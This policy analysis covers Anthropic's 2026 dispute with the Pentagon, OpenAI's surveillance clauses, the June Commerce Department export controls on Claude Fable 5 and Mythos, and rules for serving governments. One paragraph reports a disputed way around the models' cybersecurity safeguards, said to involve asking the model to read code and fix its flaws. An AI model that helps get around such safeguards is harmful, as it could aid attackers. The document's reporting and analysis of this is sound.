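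The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work on them.

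Other suppliers have probably noticed what the refusal cost Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and it estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's preliminary order in March prevented much of that loss, but a smaller company might not have survived long enough to get such an order.

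### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The extracts it published allowed use for all lawful purposes and required Americans' private information to be handled in line with existing law. Critics objected that this restated the law without adding a limit. On 2 March OpenAI announced an extra clause saying the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

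According to the new clause, the Pentagon understood it to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said that defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its models under this agreement without a further modification.

The reference to purchased data is valuable because it covers a practice the law may allow. On paper, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI quite close to those it had refused from Anthropic. But the clause begins by invoking consistency with applicable laws, so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing the law permits. The word "intentionally" creates another possible loophole. American agencies that monitor foreigners also collect many Americans' messages, which they call incidental collection. An analyst who ran a model over those messages might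 not be violating the clause.

OpenAI argued that its arrangement offered stronger protection than earlier contracts because the models would run in the cloud with OpenAI's safeguards and its cleared staff would stay involved. Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His view should be discounted somewhat because he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, but OpenAI had an equally strong interest in praising the deal. Settling the argument would require the full contract and some record of how the Pentagon uses the models, neither of which is public.

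### What outsiders can learn about government exceptions

The clause on government customers lets Anthropic negotiate different rules with them to suit their public mission and legal authorities, which allows for contracts like the one behind Claude Gov. Anthropic itself judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The clause does not require the company to name the customers, publish the changes or submit them for outside review.

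The clause also does not distinguish democracies from other governments, although Anthropic's regional bans exclude some of the worst. Almost every interior ministry has a public mission and legal authorities, and in a repressive country those authorities may include monitoring the opposition. The clause's effect therefore depends heavily on how strictly Anthropic judges adequacy.

The lawsuit revealed more about these exceptions than the policy does. Without it, the public would probably not know that the Pentagon's version permitted offensive cyber operations, or that Claude Gov's monitoring software cannot intervene and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read. When a provider and an agency agree, neither has much reason to disclose the terms, and American freedom of information law lets agencies withhold confidential business information.

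A provider can reasonably keep some details secret, since a published list of everything a model will do for an intelligence agency would help that agency's targets. But it could publish the number of government contracts with altered rules, the countries involved and the public prohibitions that each contract relaxes. That would tell outsiders more than most EU countries disclose about their surveillance exports.

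### The June 2026 controls on Fable and Mythos

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, while the Commerce Department limited who else could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a Commerce Department letter of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The concern was hacking rather than surveillance. Mythos is Anthropic's specialist cybersecurity model, and Fable is the version for the general public.

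The immediate trigger is disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that another company's report of a way around the safeguards alarmed officials. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. At least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. According to a single-source report, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

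An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problems and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, so outsiders could not compare these accounts with the reasons it gave.

The licence requirement could apply to people inside the country, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Hoefer points out that lawmakers designed these rules for separate transfers of an identifiable item, such as a file. When a model answers requests continuously, it is unclear whether the export is the model itself, each answer or the ability to get answers.

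Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, but the order itself applied only to foreigners, with no exception for allies. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the order still covered its British staff. In late June the US government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again, according to DW, but foreign defenders still had to wait.

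On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The reporting commitment could matter to foreign users if officials interpreted "malicious" broadly, since a provider's logs contain a lot of information about its users.

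Hoefer describes two standards the government could have applied. It could control only models that give an adversary abilities not available elsewhere, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability. The first standard spares models whose abilities have already spread, and Anthropic's defence relied on it. The second is easier to administer and lets the government act before the ability spreads, but it could cover nearly every leading model. The Commerce Department did not publicly choose between them, so other providers could not tell whether their models might be next.

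The two disputes show that a provider's choice of customers may carry little weight with its own government, which the provider's refusal policy does not bind. In February Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic serve a customer on terms the company had refused, and in June the Commerce Department stopped it from serving customers it had accepted.

### Three rules for friendly governments

An AI provider could apply the same rule to every government, make exceptions for trusted countries, or make exceptions where the law adequately protects the people under surveillance. The table shows how each rule would probably have treated a request for help with similar work.

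| Request | Same rule for all | Exceptions by country | Exceptions by legal safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's or Hungary's monitoring of critics | Refuse | Help, since both are EU members | Refuse, if the provider looks beyond the formal approval |
| Spain's surveillance of 18 people with court approval | Refuse | Help | Probably help |
| ICE reading a suspect's messages | Refuse | Help | Help only with a specific warrant |
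| Italy's lawful monitoring of rescue activists | Refuse | Help | Possibly help |
| Profiles of Americans from purchased data | Refuse | Help | Refuse, since no court has approved them |

A single rule for all customers is the simplest to explain, and it would have kept a provider out of all the abuses in the table. It would also have denied help to Spanish investigators who had gone to a judge. Anthropic's public policy comes close to this rule, but the company relaxed that policy for the Pentagon well before the dispute. Few providers that want defence contracts are likely to keep a single rule.

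Exceptions by country work least well. A list like Israel's from 2021 can exclude notorious governments, but any list written in 2017 would have included Poland. The list would also need to include the provider's own country, and an American company that left out the United States could expect a reaction at least as strong as the one Anthropic got.

Exceptions that depend on legal safeguards come closest to separating lawful investigations from abuse, but only if the provider examines how those safeguards work. In Hungary, the justice minister could approve surveillance for national security without a judge. In Poland, a judge approved surveillance without knowing what the agency would do. A provider would therefore have to check the warrant, the court's independence, and whether the judge knew what the model could do. The Italian case shows that even a lawful operation can target people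 who rescue others from drowning.

A provider can ask for a court order when the work runs on its own servers, but on a classified network it may never learn that anyone is under surveillance. The safeguard there has to come from government inspectors with access to the system's records. A provider could make that access a condition of the contract, though the Pentagon, which rejected two written bans, might well reject this too.

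Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveillance clauses for the Pentagon also protect only Americans. They don't cover a German journalist whose messages an American agency collects abroad, and American law protects her far less than it protects a journalist in Ohio. Under a rule based on legal safeguards, the provider would also have to consider what protects her, and it would have to refuse in many foreign intelligence cases.
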